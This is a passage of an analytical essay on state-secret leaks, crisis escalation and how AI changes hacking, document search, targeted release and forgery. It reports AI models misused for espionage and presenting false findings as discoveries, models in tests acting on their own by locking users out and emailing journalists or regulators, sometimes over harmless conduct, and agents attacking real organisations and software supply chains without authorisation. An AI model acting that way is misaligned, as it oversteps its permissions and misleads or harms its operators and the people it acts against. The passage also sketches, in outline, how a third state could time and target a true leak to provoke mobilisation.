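The FBI arrested Brinksman on 23 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) alleges that he looked up reports far outside his duties and passed them to a romantic partner who published an online newsletter. Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026) says the FBI's affidavit describes at least five CIA reports and articles dated from 11 March to 5 October. The investigators' case, as Edelson describes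 it, depends on matching his access to the reports with the couple's telephone calls and the dates of the articles. The timing is suggestive, but a couple who talk constantly will have talked shortly before almost any article. Prosecutors have not charged Chávez, whom Edelson identifies as the partner. Gosztola's *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (2026) reports that a judge rejected the government's attempt to keep Brinksman in jail.

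Sylvia had been the top military planner on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. According to an internal Pentagon report cited in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026), he failed four polygraph tests and then admitted the disclosures on video. *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) adds that he allegedly briefed a reporter in a diner from notes he had taken on a classified report about aid to Ukraine. The public knows about the admission only because someone gave the Pentagon's report to journalists. The Defense Department referred the case for prosecution, but neither the military nor federal prosecutors had charged him by 16 November, according to *В США захотели наказать раскрывшего секретные данные об Украине генерала* (Lenta.ru, 2026), a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting.

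The published accusations don't show that these investigations solved the August leak. They concern a newsletter and reporters at The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, but the orders book reached The Washington Post.

Prosecuting a leaker also risks confirming to an adversary that the published material was authentic, because the government has to argue that the defence secrets were real to convict someone of revealing them. The Justice Department has not said what Brinksman's reports were about, so Iran and Israel have less official confirmation than they might have had.

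### Why so little fighting followed

In most of these cases the leak embarrassed an ally. The cables revealed to Iran what Saudi Arabia and Bahrain had said about it in private, and revealed to host governments what American diplomats had written about them. The Discord documents showed that the United States was spying on South Korea and Ukraine, and the October documents showed that it was watching Israel. These governments had good reason to be annoyed but no reason to fight, and an ally that depends on American weapons will usually accept a private apology.

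The adversary often learned little about what it most wanted to know. In 2010 Iran already believed that Saudi Arabia was hostile, and in 2024 it already believed that Israel would retaliate. Russia already assumed that German officers had studied the Taurus missile. When a government is 95 per cent sure of something, even a document with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises its belief only to about 99.5 per cent, which is unlikely to change its policy.

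Leaders also chose not to escalate. Ahmadinejad blamed Washington for the cables instead of Riyadh, and Russia used the Taurus call for propaganda without attacking Germany. This restraint fits the argument in *Exposing Espionage* that states usually choose the less risky response when they catch each other spying. A leader whose voters had just seen proof of a planned attack would find restraint harder. None of these leaks contained a signed order to attack an unsuspecting state, so they are weak evidence of what the most inflammatory kind of leak would do.

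### Why famous cases cannot give a base rate

Six leaks (the cables, the two recordings, the Discord files, the October documents and the orders book) produced no new war between states, but six cases are too few to show that leaks hardly ever lead to war. Even if these six were a random sample of all serious leaks, the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent, because at that rate six leaks in a row would still end peacefully one time in twenty. Thirty peaceful cases would lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

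The well-known leaks are not a random sample, which is the more serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 leaks occur during crises and ten of them lead to fighting. Historians write about all ten but only 20 of the other 990. Someone who studies the famous cases will find that a third of them ended in fighting, although the true figure is 1 per cent. A leak that calms a crisis early may also go unrecorded because the crisis never grew, and a leader who quietly ignores a stolen document leaves little evidence of it.

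Leaks are also more common than any list of famous cases suggests. The 2026 war alone produced nine in about eight months: the reports on Caine's doubts, the shortage of ships in Europe and the orders book, the alleged Khamenei letters, and the five articles in the Brinksman case. Most of them will probably be forgotten.

Even a complete list would not show what leaks cause. People leak more when war seems close, as the commanders' objections illustrate, so leaks and fighting would occur together even if leaks had no effect. Measuring their effect would require comparing crises that had a leak with equally dangerous crises that did not. If 10 per cent of the crises without a leak ended in war and leaks doubled that rate, researchers would need about 200 crises in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

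The main datasets don't currently allow this comparison. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's International Crisis Behavior data cover well over 400 crises and record what triggered each one. One of the nine trigger types, "external change", covers intelligence reports, but also new weapons and shifts in the regional balance. The category therefore doesn't separate a secret that a government's own spies discovered, such as the missiles in Cuba, from one that a newspaper published. The 2007 version also ends in 2004, so it misses the leaks since 2010. The other standard dataset, on Militarized Interstate Disputes, records threats, displays and uses of force, but not what triggered them.

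Researchers could fill part of the gap by rereading the crisis histories and noting whether a secret came out, who released it, and whether it showed a plan or a weakness. They would still find few leaks in any one category and would have to rely on newspapers for leaks that changed nothing.

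## How AI changes theft, search and targeted release

Several leaks since 2010 came from people who already had access to the files, such as Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira. An outsider, by contrast, has to enter a network, copy files, find the few that matter, choose which to release and when, and get them to somebody who will act on them. Each step used to take skilled people a lot of time. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can now do much of the early work. They help less with the later steps, which depend on predicting how a government will react.

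### Entry: what hackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The group broke into only a handful of its targets. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

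Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI made these hackers more efficient but not more effective. Most of their attacks failed, and they relied on publicly available tools that a well-equipped defender can recognise. Maschmeyer also points out that Anthropic, as an AI company, has a reason to play up what its product can do, and that it published few technical details. If the group had needed the files of one particular ministry, it would probably have failed.

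Somebody who wants to inflame a crisis may not need a file from a particular ministry, because a damaging file from any of 30 offices might be enough. If they made one attempt on each office, and each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 96 per cent.

AI has also increased the number of people who can attempt such a theft. In February 2026 a small group of activists, whom nobody has publicly identified, used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to take 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, and Maschmeyer notes that human hackers had taken over 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop says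 that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. An activist with that much skill may care far more about exposing a government than about how its rival will respond.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen attackers exploit familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply, but had seen no new kinds. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers' tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

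One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Their shared use of it makes it harder to identify an attacker during a crisis, because the software a victim finds on its network could belong to a rival's spies or to a gang with no interest in the dispute.

A break-in can also worsen a crisis before anyone publishes the stolen files. The access an intruder needs to copy a defence ministry's files may be enough to damage its computers too. The Chinese group in Anthropic's account seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. A government that discovers such an intruder during a military stand-off can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

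### Entry: what AI can do in tests

The newest models do better in tests than anything in those operations. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest simulated network. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

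The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to it but no account, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research division's computers. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

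AISI made the test easier than a real attack in several ways:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One of Windows' security features was off, and the software lacked recent updates.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer ones.

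The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, so it did not resemble the networks of most large organisations. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the model's results.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for that model. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, which is still high. Models have also improved quickly. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

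Other tests show clearer limits. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Breaking into a foreign ministry with an alert security team may be closer in difficulty to that category than to attacking AISI's simulated company.

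A thief may also be unable to get or keep access to the best models. Anthropic could ban the Chinese group because it was using Anthropic's own service. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so nobody can withdraw it. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this did not show whether future open-weight models would match the larger jumps that closed models made after February. If they do, a private group could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by the middle of 2027.

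### Copying: which networks hold the secrets

Governments keep their most sensitive war plans on classified networks that are separate from the public internet. A model that can break into an ordinary office network cannot get files from a classified one without help, such as an employee who carries them out or a device that someone wrongly connects to both networks. None of the operations or tests described above shows AI stealing files from a classified network.

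In November 2026, hackers got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, use to analyse public and commercial information. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the hack did not involve classified networks or information. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), press reports say the hackers used Artex, but neither agency has confirmed this.

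The breach could still have been useful to an adversary. Ben Bernstein, of the security company Huntress, told Starks that an intruder who saw what analysts were searching for would learn a good deal about American priorities and blind spots. But search records show what analysts are interested in, not what the United States intends to do. If searches about a particular Iranian port tripled in a week, an Iranian reader might conclude that the United States was planning to bomb it, but the analysts might equally have been worried about an Iranian attack from there.

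Unclassified networks also hold emails, calendars, travel bookings and drafts. German air force officers were using an insecure connection when Russia recorded them discussing the Taurus missile. Officials often speak more freely on unclassified channels than in formal papers, and seldom record final decisions there. If AI makes unclassified material much easier to steal while classified plans stay hard to reach, more leaks will consist of gossip, worries and half-formed ideas, which are easy to quote but weak evidence of what a government will do.

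AI can also make copying harder to notice. A thief who cannot read files inside a network has to take them all, and a large transfer may set off an alarm. Anthropic reported that Claude sorted stolen data by sensitivity and usefulness, and the human operators then approved what to take in the final transfer. An intruder who sorts files before copying them can move much less data, but a defender may notice the intrusion during the sorting.

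### Search: finding the useful pages

Stealing a million files used to be of limited use to anyone who could not read them. Several hundred journalists spent about a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million files from a law firm, before publishing in April 2016. They had search software, but a keyword search finds only the words someone thinks to type. A language model can search files in several languages for the answer to a broader question, such as which messages suggest that a minister has lost confidence in the army.

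Journalists already use AI this way. In 2024 The New York Times obtained more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of an American election activist group. Its reporters used AI to transcribe the recordings and find relevant passages, then checked the passages themselves.

Thieves also use AI to analyse stolen data. In an attack on one technology company, Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked it by its value as intelligence. In Anthropic's example of this kind of work, the AI spent two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. ASIS describes another case, in which a user of a Russian-speaking forum had Claude analyse people's browsing histories and build profiles with ranked lists of their interests. Anthropic concluded that AI had extended the analysis of stolen data from extraction to profiling people and choosing victims. The purpose was criminal,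 but an intelligence service could build similar profiles of a rival state's ministers.

AISI's test gives a rough idea of what it would cost to have a model read a large set of documents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A full page is around 700 tokens, so at the same average price a model could read about 100,000 pages for $168. A person would need more than 3,000 hours at two minutes a page. The actual cost would depend on the model and how much it wrote, but would be negligible for a state.

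A model does not need to be very accurate to be useful for search. Suppose that 10 pages in a haul of 10,000 are important, and that a model flags 99 per cent of the important pages but also 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 110 pages, of which only about 10 matter, but an analyst can read all of them in an afternoon. Errors are much more dangerous if a hurried official reads only the model's summary, where false discoveries like Claude's in the Chinese campaign would look real.

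Models can also infer facts that no single page states. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to remove clues about where the agent was. The agent still named the institute, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A similar agent might work out a planned deployment from hotel bookings, fuel orders and cancelled leave. China Military's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, notes that commercial datasets can be highly revealing when combined.

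However, the result would be an analyst's conclusion rather than a leaked plan, so the exposed government could dispute it without denying that any document was genuine. A publisher who wanted to make denial difficult would do better to release a single page in the government's own words.

### Choice: why one alarming page proves little

Any large government has some pages, such as contingency plans, rejected proposals and angry emails, that would frighten a rival who read them in isolation. Suppose a peaceful state's files contain one such page per thousand, scattered at random. A haul of 10,000 pages would contain ten of them on average, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 per cent.

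If a thief publishes one of these pages, a reader should barely change their view of whether the state is peaceful. The thief would almost certainly have found such a page either way, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

Before AI, a thief could usually read only part of a haul, so what they found depended more on luck. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one alarming page for the peaceful state and for an aggressive one that has five such pages per thousand.

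| Pages searched | Peaceful state | Aggressive state | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% | 4.1 |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack, then learns that someone has found an alarming page in a set of 10,000. If the searcher checked only 500 pages, the reader should raise that estimate to about 21 per cent. If the searcher checked all 10,000, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Better search therefore makes alarming pages easier to find but makes each one less informative. Readers of a leak seldom know how many pages the publisher checked, so they may keep treating an alarming page as a chance find even when a machine has checked every page.

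The calculation assumes that alarming pages are scattered. In practice they cluster, because one planning file may contain a hundred of them. If each file has 100 pages and the alarming pages are all in one file per thousand, a haul of 10,000 pages contains only 100 files and has about a 9.5 per cent chance of including an alarming one. A thief would need a million pages to bring the chance back up to 99.995 per cent. But recent thefts have been large, and a haul of 150 gigabytes can easily hold more than a million pages.

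Some pages are also so rare in a peaceful state that selection hardly weakens them as evidence. Suppose a signed order to attack on a particular date appears once in ten million pages of such a state's files, perhaps as part of an exercise. Only about one haul of 10,000 pages in a thousand would contain one, so the order would remain strong evidence even if a machine had searched for it. A reader should therefore ask both whether a page is authentic and how many pages like it a peaceful state of the same size would have.

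Access to the full set of leaked files would help much more. Ten alarming pages in 10,000 would suggest the peaceful state in the example, and fifty would point strongly to the aggressive one. A reader could also use AI to look for documents that contradict an alarming page. In the earlier invented case of Arvenia and Belmark, somebody sent a Belmark newspaper a paper about seizing the Strait Islands but left out the minister's note rejecting the idea. If Belmark had all of Arvenia's files, a model might find the note within minutes. AI therefore makes it easier to show that a document is misleading when the rest of the files are available, which gives a publisher who wants to cause alarm a good reason to release very little.

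### Timing and delivery

A third country might gain from a fight between two others if it wants to weaken both, sell weapons to one or distract them from a dispute of its own. AI makes it easier to act on these motives but does not create them. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally.

Suppose a country called Corvia has broken into the networks of both Arvenia and Belmark. It has the genuine islands paper but holds it back, because the paper's likelihood ratio of about 1.2 is too low to alarm Belmark in a calm month.

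Six months later the two navies are facing each other in the strait. Belmark's president will mobilise the army if she thinks an attack is more likely than not. Corvia has been reading her advisers' emails and can see that she now puts the chance at 47 per cent. The paper is the same weak evidence as before, but it would now raise her estimate to just over 51 per cent, enough for her to mobilise.

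Corvia might do even better with a different reader. The leader of a party in Belmark's governing coalition believes that staffs write such papers only when a government means to use them, and so treats the paper as four times as likely if Arvenia intends to attack as if it does not. Reading it would raise this politician's estimate of the chance that Arvenia intends to attack from 47 per cent to about 78, and the politician might threaten to bring down the government unless it mobilises. Corvia could send the paper, all of it true, to this politician alone on the evening before a cabinet meeting. Arvenia would not know what Belmark was reading, so it could not explain the paper, and outside experts could not check it.

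AI helps this plan mainly by reading both governments' files continuously. It could compare thousands of documents with what each adviser fears and suggest which page to send to whom. It could also shorten the delay between theft and release. Russian military intelligence stole the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, in March 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in October. Some of that delay was probably deliberate. A military crisis may last only two weeks, but if a thief can break into a network, copy its files and search them in a few days, documents written during the crisis can influence it. A recent order is also much stronger evidence than an old plan, so faster theft could make true leaks more informative as well as more disruptive.

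The plan still requires Corvia to predict what people will do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) explains that attackers have rarely achieved lasting strategic results, partly because they could not confidently predict the effects of their operations. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with another obstacle, the shortage of expert hackers. An AI agent breaking into a computer can try many times and gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, but Corvia is trying to provoke one particular president and cannot practise first. She might respond to the leaked paper by telephoning Arvenia, which would calm the crisis and perhaps expose Corvia.

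Bad timing can also waste a leak. In May 2017, hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign on a Friday evening, a few hours before French election law barred the candidates from campaigning for the rest of the weekend. The timing gave his campaign little chance to respond, but it made French news organisations cautious about reporting the contents. Macron won easily on Sunday.

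AI may change delivery less than any other step. President Wilson believed the Zimmermann telegram largely because Britain's foreign secretary had formally handed it to his ambassador. He would have been much less likely to believe an anonymous email. With AI, a thief can write to thousands of officials and journalists in fluent local languages, but a president's staff will still want to know who sent the document and why. Corvia could send it through its own ambassador, but that would reveal Corvia's role. A third party that wants to stay hidden therefore usually has to go through a newspaper, a politician or an online channel, which tend to make the document public and give Arvenia a chance to respond.

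None of the AI-assisted thefts above is known to have produced a release like Corvia's. The early steps have all happened in real operations, and people have long been able to carry out the later ones. An operation could plausibly combine them, but any estimate of how often that would work is a guess.

### AI agents that leak on their own initiative

So far, people have chosen the targets, but an AI agent might also disclose a secret that its owner gave it for ordinary work. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests of this behavior in Claude Opus 4. The testers gave the model access to a computer, told it to take initiative and let it find evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test, Claude found apparent evidence that a drug company was about to falsify clinical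 trial results and tried to report the company to American regulators.

Anthropic ran a broader test that October on 14 models from several companies, using an auditing program called Petri. Each model worked inside a fictional organisation and came across signs of misconduct. Whether a model reported the misconduct depended heavily on how much independence its instructions gave it and how involved the organisation's leaders were. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless in the test scenario, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea.

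Agrawal and colleagues, in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), staged realistic cases of misconduct and recorded whether models told outsiders, such as regulators, without the user's knowledge. How often they did so varied widely between model families. Models reported misconduct substantially more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or they had a detailed workflow to follow.

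The 2025 tests used invented companies, not war plans, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how often a current model would do it. More recent evidence is of agents that took unauthorised actions, though not to expose wrongdoing. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An agent that ignores limits to finish a task might also send a secret file to an outside service because doing so is convenient.

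Even if an AI agent leaked something in only one task per million, a defence ministry that ran 10,000 tasks a day could expect three or four leaks a year. A human official who leaks usually acts alone, whereas thousands of copies of one model may react to the same document in the same way.

Such an agent could also misjudge what it found. Given only the islands paper, it could conclude that Arvenia was planning an illegal attack and alert Belmark or the press. The Belmark reader who had not seen the minister's note made the same mistake, and the false alarms over sugar and clean water suggest that some models would too. An agent that found a signed order for a surprise attack might prevent a war by revealing it. But Belmark would then have to decide whether the message came from an agent trying to prevent a war, a malfunctioning agent, or a foreign service posing as either.

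### Whether AI helps defenders more

Maschmeyer expects AI to make cyber conflict between states less intense. Attackers have to deceive defenders, and Maschmeyer argues that today's models are much better at detection than deception. The defenders' advantage should be greatest where the stakes are highest, because large, wealthy organisations have the most data for a model to examine. A foreign ministry would then become harder to steal from, while small organisations with poor security would suffer most. However, Maschmeyer thinks that if attacks become harder, a state might gamble on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

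Defenders are already benefiting from AI. In a two-week exercise, AISI used AI models to find and fix several faults in its own systems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

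Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and a mistaken measure can shut down the system it was meant to protect. People therefore have to approve each defensive action, which slows defenders down while attackers automate freely.

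The two views partly concern different periods. Maschmeyer assumes that defenders will adopt AI and fix the flaws it finds, while Chismon describes organisations that have not yet done so. AISI's December test, eight months after Maschmeyer's article, weakens the claim that models struggle to produce original attacks, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research. The test has no bearing on the claim about deception, because nobody was watching the network. For the next year or two, Chismon's view seems safer for unclassified government networks. Maschmeyer's prediction may hold for the best-defended classified networks.

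More hopefully, easier theft may make surprise attacks harder to prepare. If Arvenia and Belmark could each read most of the other's files, neither would have much private information left, which would weaken one of Fearon's two main causes of war. Suppose Belmark's access would reveal a real attack order 80 per cent of the time. If Belmark puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, then searches and finds no order, it should lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. The Soviet Union gained similar reassurance from its agents at NATO, who could report again the next day.

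This reassurance depends on broad and continuing access on both sides. If only Belmark could read the other side's files, it might discover a temporary advantage and attack. Governments would also adapt. President Putin kept his plans for Ukraine within a small circle, and a leader who expected thefts might write less down and consult fewer people, leaving spies little to find. Access would not solve a commitment problem either, and it could reveal one. Corvia's method offers even less reassurance, because Corvia gives Belmark one page and withholds the thousands that might have reassured it.

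## How governments judge a leak when forgeries are cheap and AI gives advice

Suppose Corvia's plan works and Belmark's president receives Arvenia's islands paper from a sender she cannot identify. Before acting on it, her government has to work out whether the paper is authentic, complete and current, and whether anyone in Arvenia decided to carry it out. The paper is authentic, but it is incomplete and out of date, and nobody in Arvenia decided to carry it out.

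### Checking that a document is authentic

Emails often carry the best technical evidence. When someone sends a message through a large provider such as Gmail, the provider's server computes a short fingerprint of the text and main headers and signs it with a private key. The provider publishes a matching public key, so anyone with the original file can check the signature. The check fails if even one letter of the signed text has changed, and a forger can't realistically make a new signature without the private key.

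A valid signature shows that the server signed an email, but not who wrote it. A hacker who takes over a minister's account can write a new email, and the server will sign it. If an old private key leaks, anyone who has it can forge messages that appear to date from when it was in use. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because some servers don't sign messages and a computer can't check a signature from a printout. War plans are seldom sent by ordinary email, so this check would rarely apply to them.

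Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed provenance record to a picture or recording, listing the device that made it and any later edits. A screenshot doesn't keep this record, and many websites remove it from uploaded files. Most genuine files still have no such record, so its absence is weak evidence of forgery. A valid record can also mislead, since it may correctly show that a camera photographed a page on 3 May even though the page was forged.

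A government can compare a leak with what its own spies, satellites and intercepts have found. This is a strong check against an outside forger, who doesn't know which details the government can verify. It is much weaker against a forger with real files to copy, and it confirms only the details that match. Corvia has been reading the emails of Belmark's officials, so it would know what they expected to see. A government convinced by its own sources may also be unable to show them to anyone else, a problem Washington had with France and Germany before the invasion of Ukraine.

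An admission like Zimmermann's confirms that a leak is genuine, but most governments would deny a real plan as firmly as a false one, so a denial is weak evidence. Their actions are more informative. If Arvenia quietly changes its codes and moves the units that the paper names, the paper is probably real, though Arvenia might just be worried that someone has broken into its network.

### Complete, current and decided

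A government can sometimes tell from page numbers, attachments and references to other papers that something is missing from a leak, but not what the missing material contained. If it doesn't have the rest of the file, it can at least ask how thoroughly the leaker searched it.

To judge whether a plan is current, analysts can check its date and whether the commanders it names are still in their posts. A recent date helps, but only a source that can report again can tell whether the plan still stands, as with NATO's plans in 1983.

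The best evidence that a government has decided to attack usually lies outside the leaked document. An attack takes money, and it needs fuel, ammunition and troops in the right places. But armies also move troops for exercises, and a leader may make the same preparations just to frighten a rival into concessions. A leader may also decide without leaving much on paper, as Putin seems to have done before 2022, so the lack of a signed order is weak evidence that no attack is planned.

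### What cheap forgeries do to a true document

Forgeries make even genuine documents less informative. In the earlier example, Belmark could expect to see a signed attack order in half of the cases where Arvenia intended to attack and in one in 200 of the cases where it did not, a likelihood ratio of 100. Now suppose that, whatever Arvenia intends, forgers sometimes circulate a false order that Belmark cannot tell from a real one. The table shows the effect on a government that initially believes an attack is 10 per cent likely.

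| Chance that a convincing forgery circulates | Likelihood ratio of seeing an order | Belief in an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 92% |
| 1% | 34 | 79% |
| 5% | 9.6 | 52% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 25% |

Authentication can restore much of the value as evidence that leaks lose when forgeries are cheap. If a test accepts 95 per cent of genuine orders and only 10 per cent of forgeries, an order that passes it would raise the belief in the last row from 25 to about 69 per cent. Even an imperfect test can therefore help, but only if it is finished before the government has to respond.

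### The Gulf crisis of 2017

Early on 24 May 2017, hackers posted false quotations from Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website of Qatar's state news agency. The quotations had him calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement. Qatar has said it sent out alerts within 45 minutes saying the report was false, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting it. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media, and in the first week of June they broke off relations and closed their borders with Qatar. This account comes from *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Independent.

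Readers usually trust a statement on an official website. The hackers had posted these quotations on the news agency's own site, so anyone who checked where they came from would have wrongly concluded that they were genuine.

American intelligence officials later told the Post that senior members of the UAE's government had discussed the operation the day before it happened, but the officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE denied any role, and its minister for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, repeated the denial in London, according to DW. *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, from Qatar's Government Communications Office, cites website logs that show a spike in visits from the UAE in the hour before the hack. The logs fit the American account but don't show who carried out the hack.

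If the Americans were right, the UAE knew the quotations were forged and wanted a pretext. In that case, proof of forgery could not end the dispute, because the dispute didn't depend on the quotations. The Gulf monarchies had already quarrelled in 2013 over Qatar's support for the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Malcolm Nance, a former American counterterrorism officer, told Snopes (2017) that he did not believe the false report had caused the crisis.

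Genuine emails were circulating at almost the same time. By 3 June a group calling itself GlobalLeaks had given journalists messages from the Hotmail account of Yousef al-Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington. According to IBTimes UK, they included 55 pages that somebody seemed to have printed and then photographed, which would have removed any digital signature.

HuffPost therefore had to ask Otaiba's correspondents about the emails. It shared the contents with eight of them, and none denied the exchanges. The embassy confirmed that the address was his. The Intercept (2017) adds that he used the account for most of his Washington business and that the UAE had confirmed the hack. This is good evidence that the emails were real, though it doesn't verify every line. A blog post, *Food for thought* (2017), notes that Otaiba himself had not confirmed the emails and says they were released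 selectively, a few at a time, to embarrass the UAE and help Qatar.

The emails revealed a long effort to win over Washington's policy experts on the issues in dispute with Qatar. They embarrassed the ambassador, but he kept his post and the boycott lasted until January 2021. In this crisis, a government's existing wish to act on a text mattered more than whether the text was true.

### False passages in real files

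A forger can also hide false information among genuine documents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named this technique in its report *Tainted Leaks* (2017). The report's main case began on 7 October 2016, when David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Kremlin, typed his password into a fake Google page. Two weeks later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hackers, published several of his documents. Most showed no sign of tampering, but someone had rewritten a report about an investigative project at Radio Liberty, an American government broadcaster.

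The original listed 14 articles and the published version listed 24. Most of the added articles concerned corruption around President Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The forger also removed references to Radio Liberty, so that one broadcaster's project looked like a secret campaign to pay Russian journalists. Russian state media presented the altered document as proof of an American plot to start a revolution. Almost all the added articles existed, so a reporter who looked them up would have found them and perhaps trusted the document more.

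Citizen Lab could prove the changes only because Satter supplied the original. CyberBerkut had posted screenshots, which lack the hidden data that might show when a file was edited. CyberBerkut also altered files from the Open Society Foundations to suggest that the American grant-maker funded Navalny's organisation. Another website later published the same files unaltered, which exposed the changes. The forger had also made small mistakes, such as putting a sum of money in a column for dates. A language model could help a forger catch such errors and match the style of the surrounding text.

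Checking a sample of leaked files is a poor way to detect a forgery. If one page in 1,000 is false and a reporter verifies 50 pages at random, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent. A clean sample then makes the other 950 pages look trustworthy. A government should instead check the page it intends to act on, which may require help from the victim. Citizen Lab points out that victims may be unable or unwilling to release their originals, especially sensitive ones. A defence ministry, for example, would have to publish a secret document to show that the leaked version had been altered.

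Victims of a leak can exploit the same uncertainty. When hackers released Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails in 2017, his staff quickly warned that fakes were among them, which made journalists more cautious. His staff later claimed to have planted some fakes themselves to waste the hackers' time. A defence ministry could plant fakes too, but its allies might mistake a fake plan for a real one.

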